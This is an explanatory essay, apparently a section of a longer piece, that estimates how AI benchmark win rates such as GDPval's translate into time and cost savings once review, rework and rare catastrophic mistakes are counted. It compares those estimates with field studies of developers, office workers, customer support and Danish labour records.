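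Commercial interests could influence all of these tests except perhaps the university-led one. OpenAI sells models and benefits when they appear to match professionals. Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which helped build the Remote Labor Index, sell data or expertise for training models, and a low score draws attention to a weakness their products could fix. SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to its research, and its data partners have much the same interest as Mercor. These interests may affect which tasks each organisation considers worth testing, though they don't make the results wrong.

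Which test is more useful depends on the work. A chip designer would learn more from GDPx than from GDPval, whose 44 occupations don't include chip design. GDPx doesn't cover insurance, so an insurance company would learn more from GDPval, where one task is to turn two field investigators' notes into a report on an insurance claim.

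## From a win rate to time and money saved

An insurance company that has AI write its claim reports will want to know how much time and money this saves. It can't work that out from the win rate alone, because someone has to check each report and rewrite the ones that aren't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the savings with a short formula that includes the checking and rewriting.

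### Trying once, then redoing the work

In the scenario they call "try 1 time, then fix it", a professional gives the task to a model, reviews the draft, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time needed to review its draft, H is the time the professional would need alone, and w is the model's win rate. The professional spends R on every task but H only on those where the model fails.

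For the gold subset, H averages 404 minutes. R is 109 minutes, the average time graders spent on a question when they first saw it. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and had a win rate of 39.0%, so the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

This is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. Without review and rework, the speed-up would be 404 / 4.5, or 90.

The same formula applies to cost. At median US wages, the professional's time costs $361 per task and the review costs $86, while GPT-5 costs about 76 cents. The expected cost is $307, which saves $54 per task and makes the work 1.18 times cheaper.

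Patwardhan and colleagues also consider a professional who keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. This takes 1/w attempts on average, so the expected time is (M + R) / w, or 291 minutes for GPT-5. Their results for four OpenAI models are below. A figure under 1 means using the model is slower or more expensive than working alone.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, no review | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries | Cost improvement, one try | Cost improvement, repeated tries |
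|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models but would have wasted the most time, because professionals would have reviewed so many drafts that they then discarded. A model saves time only if its win rate is above (M + R) / H. With GPT-5's figures, this threshold is 113.5 / 404, or 28%, and o4-mini's win rate was barely above it.

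The figures for repeated tries are less reliable because they are based on the assumption that every new draft is equally likely to succeed. When Zeinali and colleagues had a model do each GDPval task twice, its successes clustered on certain tasks, so a task that has failed once is more likely than average to fail again. If the professional allows GPT-5 two attempts and the attempts are independent, the speed-up is 1.21. If a task that fails once always fails again, the second review is wasted and the speed-up is 0.94, which is slower than working alone.

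Patwardhan and colleagues think their estimate understates the time and money the model saves, because a professional would correct the request after a bad draft and review the next one faster. That seems likely when the draft failed because of a misunderstanding, but less likely when the model lacks the skill.

### Review time limits the savings

Even if a model won every comparison, its work would still need review, so the expected time would be 113.5 minutes and the speed-up at most about 3.6 times. A faster or cheaper model would barely change this, since GPT-5 already accounts for less than five of those minutes and less than a dollar of the cost.

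GPT-5.5's 84.9% gives

4.5 + 109 + 0.151 × 404 = 174.5 minutes

This is a speed-up of 2.3 times and, by the same method, a saving of about $220 per task. Both figures are rough, because the 84.9% includes ties and the other inputs come from 2025.

If GPT-5.5 tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking, counting only its clear wins would lower the speed-up to 1.6 times. But there is a good case for including ties, because a draft as good as the professional's should be just as usable.

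Newer models may also take longer. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.2 Thinking as producing GDPval deliverables at more than 11 times the speed of professionals and for less than 1% of the cost. Eleven times the speed would mean about 37 minutes per task. With that time and the model's win-or-tie rate of 70.9%, the formula gives a speed-up of only 1.5. The 11 is correct as a comparison of working speeds, but it greatly overstates the time an employer would save. But a professional can do other work while the model runs, so the 37 minutes delay the result without taking up anyone's working time.

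Review time matters more, and a review at work may take much more or much less than the 109 minutes. Someone who already knows the task and has only one draft to read could be much faster than a grader. But graders only had to decide which deliverable was better, while a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for every citation in it and might need longer. The table shows how the speed-up changes with review time, keeping the other inputs the same.

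| Review time | Win rate 39% | Win rate 84.9% | Win rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 minutes | 1.12 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 55 minutes | 1.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 20 minutes | 1.5 | 4.7 | 16 |

Faster review saves more time with a strong model than with a weak one. At a 39% win rate, people spend most of their time redoing failed tasks, so even very quick reviews save little.

The professional's time is uncertain too. Patwardhan and colleagues use 404 minutes in their formula, but their summary of the same 220 tasks gives an average of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes. They don't explain the difference. Using 569 minutes would raise GPT-5's speed-up from 1.12 to 1.24. The people who wrote the tasks estimated the times and other professionals checked the estimates, but nobody timed the work.

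Using averages for w and H also makes the formula overstate the savings when a model fails more often on long tasks, as the 2025 models did. The worker from the previous section has eight one-hour deliverables and two 16-hour ones, an average of four hours each. If AI matches the worker on all the short ones and fails on both long ones, the failure rate is 20%, so the formula allows 0.8 hours of rework per task. The actual rework is 32 hours over ten tasks, or 3.2 hours each. GDPval's published results don't show how much the formula overstates the savings from such a model.

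### Changing the assumptions

The formula also simplifies how people use drafts. The table shows how GPT-5's speed-up changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. The figures of one half, one in ten and 30 minutes are illustrative.

| Changed assumption | GPT-5's speed-up | The original formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | |
| The professional uses every losing draft that is fit for use | 2.18 | understates the saving |
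| A failed draft saves half the work of redoing the task | 1.71 | understates the saving |
| A colleague spends 109 minutes reviewing human work too | 1.20 | understates the saving |
| One winning draft in ten is unusable | 1.08 | overstates the saving |
| Writing the request takes 30 minutes | 1.04 | overstates the saving |

The largest change comes from dropping the assumption that a losing draft is useless. When other professionals rated GPT-5's losing deliverables, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, so about 18% of its drafts would be unfit for use and need redoing. The resulting speed-up of 2.18 is nearly as high as the original formula's result for GPT-5.5, which has more than twice the win rate. GPT-5 could therefore have saved an employer much more than a speed-up of 1.12 would, but only if the work had to be adequate rather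 than as good as an experienced professional's.

A draft that is unfit for use may still save time, since the professional might keep its structure and data tables and rewrite the rest. It could also waste time if finding and removing the errors takes longer than starting again, but a sensible professional who notices this will start again.

Human work is often reviewed too, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. If a supervisor would spend the same 109 minutes reviewing a deliverable from a human or an AI, the time taken with AI should be compared with 513 minutes of human work and review. GPT-5's speed-up then rises only to 1.20, because when its draft fails, the supervisor has to review both the draft and the human replacement.

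Other assumptions favour the model. A winning draft may not be ready to use, since it only has to be better than one professional's attempt. The best evidence on this for newer models comes from *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), for which investment bankers wrote 100 tasks based on work they had done, such as building a financial model for an acquisition or preparing slides for a client. The tasks take bankers five hours on average. Bankers then rated AI deliverables from 1 ("unusable") to 5 ("sendable as-is"), based on how close each was to something they would send to their boss.

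None of the AI deliverables got a 5. A rating of 4 or 5 meant that a deliverable needed light edits at most. To extend these ratings to every task, Lau and colleagues found the rubric score that best separated deliverables rated 4 or 5 from the rest. An automated grader then scored the models' work. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models tested, reached the threshold on 16% of tasks, while its win-or-tie rate on GDPval is 83.0%.

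Much of that gap probably comes from the tasks, because GDPval doesn't include investment banking and its tasks rarely require several files whose numbers must all agree. The standards also differ, and a junior banker's first draft might not earn a 5 either. Still, 16% is below the 28% needed to save time under the formula. If review takes about the same share of the total time in banking as in GDPval, a banker who gave these tasks to GPT-5.4 and redid every draft that needed more than light edits would lose time. The banker could save time overall by editing the better failed drafts instead of starting again.

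The formula also leaves out the time spent writing the request. GDPval supplies a detailed prompt and the right files, but at work someone has to collect the files and write down things that a colleague would already know. GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task, so a professional who spent longer than that on the request would finish sooner working alone. With the 84.9% rate, the saving is about 230 minutes, so the request could take much longer before it cancelled the saving.

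Finally, the formula assumes the reviewer is always right about which drafts to redo. Reviewers can miss errors that a draft's presentation hides, and at work they have no human deliverable to compare with the AI's. At a win rate of 84.9%, a reviewer who wrongly rejects one in ten good drafts adds 34 minutes to the average task. One who wrongly accepts one in ten bad drafts appears to save six minutes, because nobody redoes the task. A reviewer who skimmed and approved every draft would produce the largest calculated saving, because the formula leaves out the consequences of approving bad work.

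### The cost of a bad mistake

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which they say can be disproportionately high in some fields. Their severity ratings allow a rough estimate of how often such mistakes occur. If about 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, then roughly 1.8% of all its deliverables were, or about one in 55.

Let c be the share of drafts with a catastrophic mistake, m the share of those that the reviewer misses, and L the cost of a missed mistake beyond what it would have cost to redo the task. The expected loss per task is

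c × m × L

GPT-5 saves $54 per task. If every catastrophic draft (1.8% of tasks) got through, this saving would disappear once the average mistake cost about $3,000 ($54 / 0.018). A reviewer who caught 90% of these drafts would let one through about every 550 tasks, and the break-even cost would rise to about $30,000.

The "catastrophic" category includes both insulting a customer, which may cost less than $3,000, and giving a wrong diagnosis, which could easily cost more than $30,000. A hotel and a hospital with the same model, the same win rate and equally careful reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model saves money.

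The 1.8% may be too high, because professionals make catastrophic mistakes too and only the AI's additional ones should count against it. If professionals made half as many as GPT-5, the break-even costs would double. But the 1.8% may also be too low, because it leaves out any catastrophic mistake in a winning draft. Such a mistake would be especially hard to catch, since a grader had already preferred that draft to a professional's.

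"Bad" drafts are far more common, at about 16% of GPT-5's output. If reviewers missed all of them, the saving would disappear once each one cost $340 more than redoing the task. But the paper's examples are rambling, irrelevant or incoherent answers, and a reviewer who reads the draft at all should notice most of those.

For newer models, the share of catastrophic mistakes is unknown. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2 included no severity ratings, and the banking study measures how close a draft is to being ready to send, not how much harm it would do. Lau and colleagues had bankers identify the criteria a deliverable must meet to be acceptable for a client, and GPT-5.4 met all of them on only 2% of tasks. Missing one would usually be embarrassing or expensive if the file reached a client, but most such failures would probably not count as catastrophic in GDPval's sense.

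The break-even cost for a model with an 84.9% win-or-tie rate therefore depends on a guess about how often it makes catastrophic mistakes. If its losses are catastrophic as often as GPT-5's were, it makes fewer catastrophic mistakes than GPT-5 because it loses less often. If it improved on GPT-5 only by avoiding milder failures, it makes catastrophic mistakes just as often.

| | GPT-5 | 84.9% model, 3% of losses catastrophic | 84.9% model, catastrophic mistakes as common as GPT-5's |
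|---|---|---|---|
| Saving per task before mistakes | $54 | $220 | $220 |
| Drafts with a catastrophic mistake | 1.8% | 0.45% | 1.8% |
| Break-even cost, all missed | $3,000 | $48,000 | $12,000 |
| Break-even cost, 90% caught | $30,000 | $480,000 | $120,000 |

The newer model saves more on each task, so in both cases its mistakes can cost more before they cancel out the savings. That limit is four times higher in one case than in the other, even though the win rate is the same. A company considering AI for risky work would learn more from a few hundred severity ratings of a current model's output than from seeing the win rate rise by another point or two.

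An expected loss can also be misleading when mistakes are rare and large. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines risk in a similar way, as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, but leaves it out of the overall reliability score because a good average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Suppose a missed mistake costs $20,000 and happens about once in 550 tasks. The average cost is about $37 per task, so GPT-5 would still save $17. A large company with thousands of tasks could treat this as an ordinary expense, but a self-employed accountant might save $54 a task for a year and then lose more than the year's savings to a single mistake.

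### Why an average doesn't describe reliability

How much review the work needs depends on whether the model's failures are predictable, which a win rate doesn't measure. If a model with a win rate of 84.9% fails unpredictably, a professional has to check every draft, and the speed-up is 2.3. If the employer knows in advance which tasks the model will do well, professionals can skip reviewing those and do the others themselves. The average time then falls to 65 minutes, a speed-up of 6.2. Real failures are never perfectly predictable, so an employer who learns where the model fails could raise the speed-up from 2.3 towards 6.2 but not reach it.

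Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency, one part of reliability, by running each task several times. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks for AI agents and combined consistency with measures of robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy.

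Strong models can be inconsistent even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and they could answer at least one question in every family. When they had to succeed consistently across a family, their average score fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

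If every question had an independent 3% chance of failure, a model would get four in a row right 88.5% of the time, close to the observed average. If the failures had all been in the same few families, the figure would have stayed near 97%. The models' mistakes were therefore mostly spread thinly over many families they could usually handle. The mistakes were partly predictable, since 73% of the wrong answers in the study involved visual perception. A user could learn to check anything that depends on reading an image, but still wouldn't know which image the model would misread.

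Kelly and colleagues built the exam from short-answer questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so its percentages don't carry over to professional work, but the arithmetic does. If a model has an independent 84.9% chance of matching a professional on each deliverable, it will match the professional on ten in a row only 19% of the time. This matters because a client who receives ten reports from the same firm may judge it by the worst one.

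In the banking study, success was much more predictable. GPT-5.4 passed 16% of tasks on an average run, and it passed the same 13% of tasks on all three runs. If its passes had been spread at random, it would have passed fewer than 1% of tasks all three times. A bank could find out which tasks GPT-5.4 does well by trying each kind several times, and give it only those.

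## Productivity where AI is in use

The savings formula relies on assumptions about how long review takes and what people do with failed drafts. A field study follows people who use AI in their jobs and measures the combined result. If the golf club gave AI to half of its concierges, a field study would count the working time they spent writing requests, waiting for drafts, correcting them and asking the manager which calendar to check.

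GDPval compares AI alone with a person alone, while a field study compares people who have AI with people who don't, so their results can differ a lot. A model that loses almost every comparison with an expert can still help someone who gives it only the parts of a task it does well. People may also save little time with a model that wins most comparisons if the deliverables being compared are a small part of their job.

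Field studies take so long that newer models have usually replaced the ones tested by the time the results appear. People who volunteer may be unusually keen on AI, or unusually willing to work without it. Counts of documents or lines of code can also overstate output, since they rise when people split their work into smaller pieces or let AI pad it.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

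METR's first trial avoided the problem with output measures by fixing the tasks in advance. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug reports and requests for new features, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

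When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long they spent on each task, including changes they made after another developer had reviewed the code. The measured effect was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took about 19% longer with AI than without it, with a 95% range of 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, although their own records for each task showed the opposite. Economists had predicted a 39% time saving, and machine-learning researchers 38%.

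AI could not slow down someone who used it only when it helped. The developers must have used it on tasks where it slowed them down, and they had no reason to stop because they mistakenly thought it was saving them time. In the savings formula, too, a professional who believed a weak model was saving time would keep reviewing drafts that weren't worth reviewing.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. Many of the likely causes were specific to the setting. The developers were working on projects they already knew well, which had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. The researchers say the result doesn't mean that AI was useless in other work or that later models wouldn't help these developers.

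### The tasks missing from the follow-up

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can carry out a whole coding task. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
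| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later ranges include zero effect. METR still thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

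An experiment can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks on which it helps. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves no time on six of them and halves the time on the other four, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI helps, the experiment covers 14 hours of work that AI reduces to 13, and the measured saving is about 7%.

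Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, this too would make AI look less useful. Tasks were harder to time than before, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Others said the quality of their work on a task differed depending on whether they used AI.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) explores how much larger the gain might be. Its adjustments for missing tasks and developers raise the overall speed-up from 6% to about 20%. Its author chose assumptions that favour a large effect and doesn't present the 20% as a best guess.

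People report much larger gains when asked directly. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the AI tools they had around March 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These estimates can both be true, because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an extra dashboard. But the developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by almost 40 percentage points, and METR warns that such questions are hard to answer accurately.

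### Novices gain more than experts

The best-known field study of generative AI is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It followed customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Among 5,172 agents, those with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, and less experienced workers gained most, according to Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026). The assistant used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which is older than ChatGPT and much weaker than current models.

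This helps explain why METR's experts did so badly. A new support agent can learn from a suggested reply what an experienced colleague would have written, but a developer with five years on a project has less to learn from a model that is new to the code. This difference also means that win rates can understate usefulness, because a draft that loses to an experienced professional's work may still be far better than a newcomer's.

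Customer support has since moved from suggested replies to agents that talk to customers themselves. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such an agent on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. The trial ran for 17 days in August 2024, about 21 months before the paper appeared, and involved 647 support workers and 680,676 chats. In the trial, 302 of the workers supervised the agent on standard requests and handled everything else themselves, while the other 345 did all their chats without it.

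Fewer than 10% of chats were suitable for the agent. Those chats became shorter on average, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem, but they gave substantially lower ratings. Human supervisors could rescue a chat when the agent couldn't solve a technical problem. They were less successful when the system called them in because the customer was already annoyed. In those chats they also wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, perhaps partly because these chats, unlike their others, didn't count toward a quality bonus.

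Ratings are an imperfect measure, since customers rated only 17% of chats. But workers with the agent switched away less often from the difficult chats they still handled themselves, and those chats went better. A comparison of deliverables could not have found this effect, because it would have covered only the agent's replies, which got lower ratings. Over all chats, service became faster with no material change in quality.

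### Less email, but just as many meetings

GDPval's tasks are closer to office work than to customer support. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest randomised trial of an AI office assistant, which covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. Microsoft, which sells Copilot and employed most of the researchers, used the programs' activity logs to measure what people did.

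The table shows the main results. The margins are 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors. "Regular use" means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Measure | Before | Effect of receiving Copilot | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of email per week | 11.65 | −1.29 (± 0.37) | −3.56 (± 0.86) |
| Hours of Teams meetings per week | 5.22 | +0.08 (± 0.09) | +0.19 (± 0.22) |
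| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | +0.03 (± 0.05) | +0.07 (± 0.10) |
| Hours from starting a document to completing it | 187 | −4.9 (± 13.9) | −9.8 (± 27.6) |

Only the change in time spent on email is clearly different from zero. It amounts to about 3% of a 40-hour week for the average worker who received Copilot and about 9% for regular users. The figure for regular users is probably somewhat too high, because the method counts any time saved by occasional users as part of the regular users' savings.

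Dillon and colleagues found that documents with several contributors were finished about 42 hours sooner, out of 288, plus or minus 31 hours. They suggest that people changed what they could change alone, such as how they dealt with their inboxes. Shortening a meeting requires colleagues to agree, and most of these workers had only one close colleague with Copilot.

Workers' employers predicted their Copilot use better than their own work habits did. The average worker used Copilot in 41% of weeks, but the average ranged from 6% at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm explained about 26% of the variation in use, while earlier patterns of email, meetings and writing explained 12%.

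The activity logs contain no information about the quality of the work or how people used the hours they saved. People could have spent that time on more valuable work or done very little with it, and neither would show up in the number of documents.

### Hours and earnings in Denmark

If AI made workers much more productive, they might earn more or work less. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for these effects in Danish government records. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including lawyers, accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours, then compared the pay and hours of workers who had taken up AI chatbots with those of similar workers who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT arrived.

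The study found no difference in earnings or hours, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. It also found no difference for people who used chatbots every day or for those who reported large benefits. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and dismissed people at about the same rates as those that didn't.

Adopters chose to use AI, so hidden differences between them and other workers could have masked an effect. A larger limitation is that the records cover hours and pay, and workers can become more productive without either changing. For example, an accountant might finish the accounts in half the time and use the rest to check them more carefully. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. An earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), reported average time savings of only 3% and found that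 little of any productivity gain reached wages.

The results therefore rule out large effects on pay and hours by the end of 2024, but not a modest rise in output. They also show that the effects depend on how employers introduce the tools. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied their own chatbots and trained people, 28% of workers used chatbots daily and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Without such support, about 7% used them daily.

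AI has had only a small effect on overall US productivity growth so far, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June. Most American firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

### What happens when agents write the code

Software developers took up agents early, so their work offers the most evidence on recent tools. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms to compare those that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool made coding more productive, but the gain was not fully reflected in how much software the firms produced or how many people they employed.

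When developers used agents, the delay came from code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes similar data from another analytics company. In its panel of 22,000 developers, individual gains persisted into May 2026 while review time grew several times faster. Neither study randomly assigned the tools, and firms may adopt agents when they are already changing in other ways. But the pattern is what one would expect if AI speeds up writing code and people still have to check it.

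Studies of AI use find much faster change. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people using OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. By June, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role was generating 13 times as much text with AI as in November 2025. An agent can generate a lot of text while producing one short memo, so this increase does not mean that legal staff became 13 times as productive.

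Epoch AI tried to measure output more directly in the public code of Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each accepted change. By their estimates, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work in a day on a small but growing share of working days. This method is better than counting lines of code, but the estimates come from AI models, and a change that would take days to reproduce may not be one anybody would have paid for.

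In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude, people said that the most valuable uses often required the company to reorganise roles and workplaces around AI. These are the impressions of Anthropic's customers, not measurements, but they are consistent with the Copilot trial, in which people with a new tool and an unchanged workplace saved time only on their own email.

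### GDPval gains and business use

None of these studies compares GDPval results with what happened in the same kind of work. The closest attempt is OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, which Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar published on 2 December 2026. They studied whether people at businesses that pay for ChatGPT used OpenAI's most capable reasoning models more after those models improved.

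Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly requests per active user to these models rose 3.5 times between 20 April and 22 November, while requests to all models rose 1.4 times. The period covers the releases of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

Mokski and Sarkar then compared 19 kinds of department, such as engineering, sales and administration. The share of messages going to frontier models tended to grow faster in departments for which GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tasks, with a correlation of 0.34.

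A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 that there is no linear relationship. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that one quantity accounts for in the other:

0.34² = 0.116, or about 12%

The other 88% of the differences in growth between departments had nothing to do with GDPval gains, at least in a straight-line relationship.

Even the 12% is very uncertain, because it comes from only 19 departments. The usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.14 to 0.69. At the lower end, departments with larger gains would have slightly slower growth. At the upper end, GDPval gains would account for nearly half of the variation. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur about 15% of the time.

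Noise in the GDPval scores may have weakened the correlation. Dividing the 220 published tasks among 19 departments leaves an average of fewer than 12 for each, so a department's apparent gain could depend on one or two tasks. OpenAI has 1,320 tasks and may have used more than the 220 it published. If half the variation in measured gains were noise, and OpenAI measured usage perfectly, the correlation between usage and true gains would be 0.34 / √0.5, or about 0.48.

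The correlation could also be inflated because growth was measured proportionally. A department whose share rose from 5% to 10% counted as growing by 100%, while one that went from 50% to 60% grew by only 20%. GDPval scores had the most room to improve in departments where earlier models did badly. If people in those departments had also made little use of frontier models, their use had the most room for proportional growth. GDPval gains and growth in use could then be correlated even if GPT-5.6's performance had no effect on anyone's decision to use it.

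A stronger correlation still wouldn't show that people got more done. Someone may send more requests because the model is useful, because it needs several attempts, or because their employer has told everyone to use it. A better model might need fewer requests for the same job. Newsroom America quotes the researchers' conclusion that benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage" but don't account for everything that influences usage.

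The strength of such links can also change quickly. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports an estimate that, across several AI companies, a 10-point rise in measured model intelligence went with 20% more traffic from developers. In late 2025, the same rise went with nearly 69% more.

### Why the field effects look so small

Comparing each field study with the win rate of a model from the same period removes much of the apparent conflict between a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% and a 3% saving in working time. The fourth column shows what the savings formula predicts for someone who tries that model once on every GDPval task and redoes the failures.

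| Field study | OpenAI model of the period | GDPval rate | Predicted change in time | Field result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot trial, 2023–24 | GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15% longer | 1.3 hours less email a week |
| Danish records, to December 2024 | GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15% longer | Hours and pay within 2% |
| METR, early 2025 | o3 | 35.2% | 7% shorter | 19% longer |
| METR, late 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% | 11% shorter | 4% and 18% shorter |

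The match is loose because METR's developers mostly used Claude in the first trial, coding isn't typical of GDPval, and office workers used Copilot for small jobs such as summarising emails, where even a weak model can save time. GPT-5.2, which would have a much higher predicted saving, also came out before METR published its second set of results. Still, the formula predicts little or no saving from most of the models in these studies, and none of the trials used a model as strong as GPT-5.5, so their small effects are poor evidence that 84.9% is wrong.

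Old models can't be the whole explanation, though, because a current model could have modest effects for several other reasons. Suppose self-contained deliverables take up 30% of a job and the worker uses a model with GPT-5.5's rate on all of them. With the same inputs as before, the formula gives a saving of 17% of all working time. Each of the next rows changes one assumption.

| Change | Working time saved |
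|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| The worker uses AI on only 40% of suitable tasks | 7% |
| Suitable tasks take up 15% of the job | 9% |
| Review takes twice as long | 9% |
| The model's work is good enough 64% of the time | 11% |
| All four together | 0.5% |

No single change is extreme. The 64%, for example, is what GPT-5.5's win rate would be if it tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking did. Together, the changes almost eliminate the saving. A field study that found an 8% saving would not show which change was responsible.

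The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others. Slow adoption clearly lowers the average gain, since Copilot saved regular users nearly three times as much email time, on average, as it saved all the people who received it. Slow adoption explains less of the Danish results, which were no different for daily users. Work outside the tests also matters. At Alibaba, more than nine in ten chats were unsuitable for the agent, and Copilot did not change the time people spent in meetings.

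There is good evidence that AI adds review work in software, where the records of 718 firms show reviewers becoming the bottleneck, but much less evidence in other professions. A lawyer may check an AI draft faster than a developer checks code, or may need longer because contracts have nothing like automatic tests.

The field studies are least informative about whether win rates are inflated. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about half of the AI code that had passed automatic tests, so a good score can overstate how much work is usable. But that score came from tests, not from experts' preferences. Showing that a win rate is inflated would require evidence that AI fails in real use on the same kind of deliverable for which graders preferred its work, and small savings across a whole job don't provide that evidence.

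### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about where the time goes.

| Explanation | What a study should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Older models | The same workers save more when they repeat the trial with a newer model |
| Slow adoption | People assigned to use AI regularly save much more than people who only receive access |
| Work outside the tests | Large savings on self-contained deliverables and almost none on the rest of the job |
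| Review costs | Less time spent on drafting, but more on checking and rework |
| Inflated win rates | Workers reject or rewrite many drafts that blinded graders preferred |

A firm could test most of these in one trial. It would collect a few hundred upcoming assignments, then randomly give some to people with a current model and others to people without one. Everyone would record the time they spent writing requests, drafting, checking, reworking and talking to colleagues. For the AI assignments, the firm would also keep the model's first draft. Outside experts would compare that draft blind with a colleague's work on the same assignment, as in GDPval, and the employee responsible for the assignment would decide whether the draft was usable.

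If experts preferred the drafts or called a tie 85% of the time, but the employees could use only 50% of them, the win rate would be a poor guide to how many drafts were usable, even on identical tasks. If the employees could use 85% but the firm saved little time, the researchers would check the time records to see whether checking or other work had taken up the time the drafts saved.

METR found that recruiting people for such a trial has become difficult. Its proposals include shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and giving every developer the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding the work AI helps with most, but the tasks would no longer be the developers' own work. METR could also randomly assign each developer to use AI on everything or on nothing. That would reduce withholding, but even more people would refuse to take part, and the results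 would be less precise.
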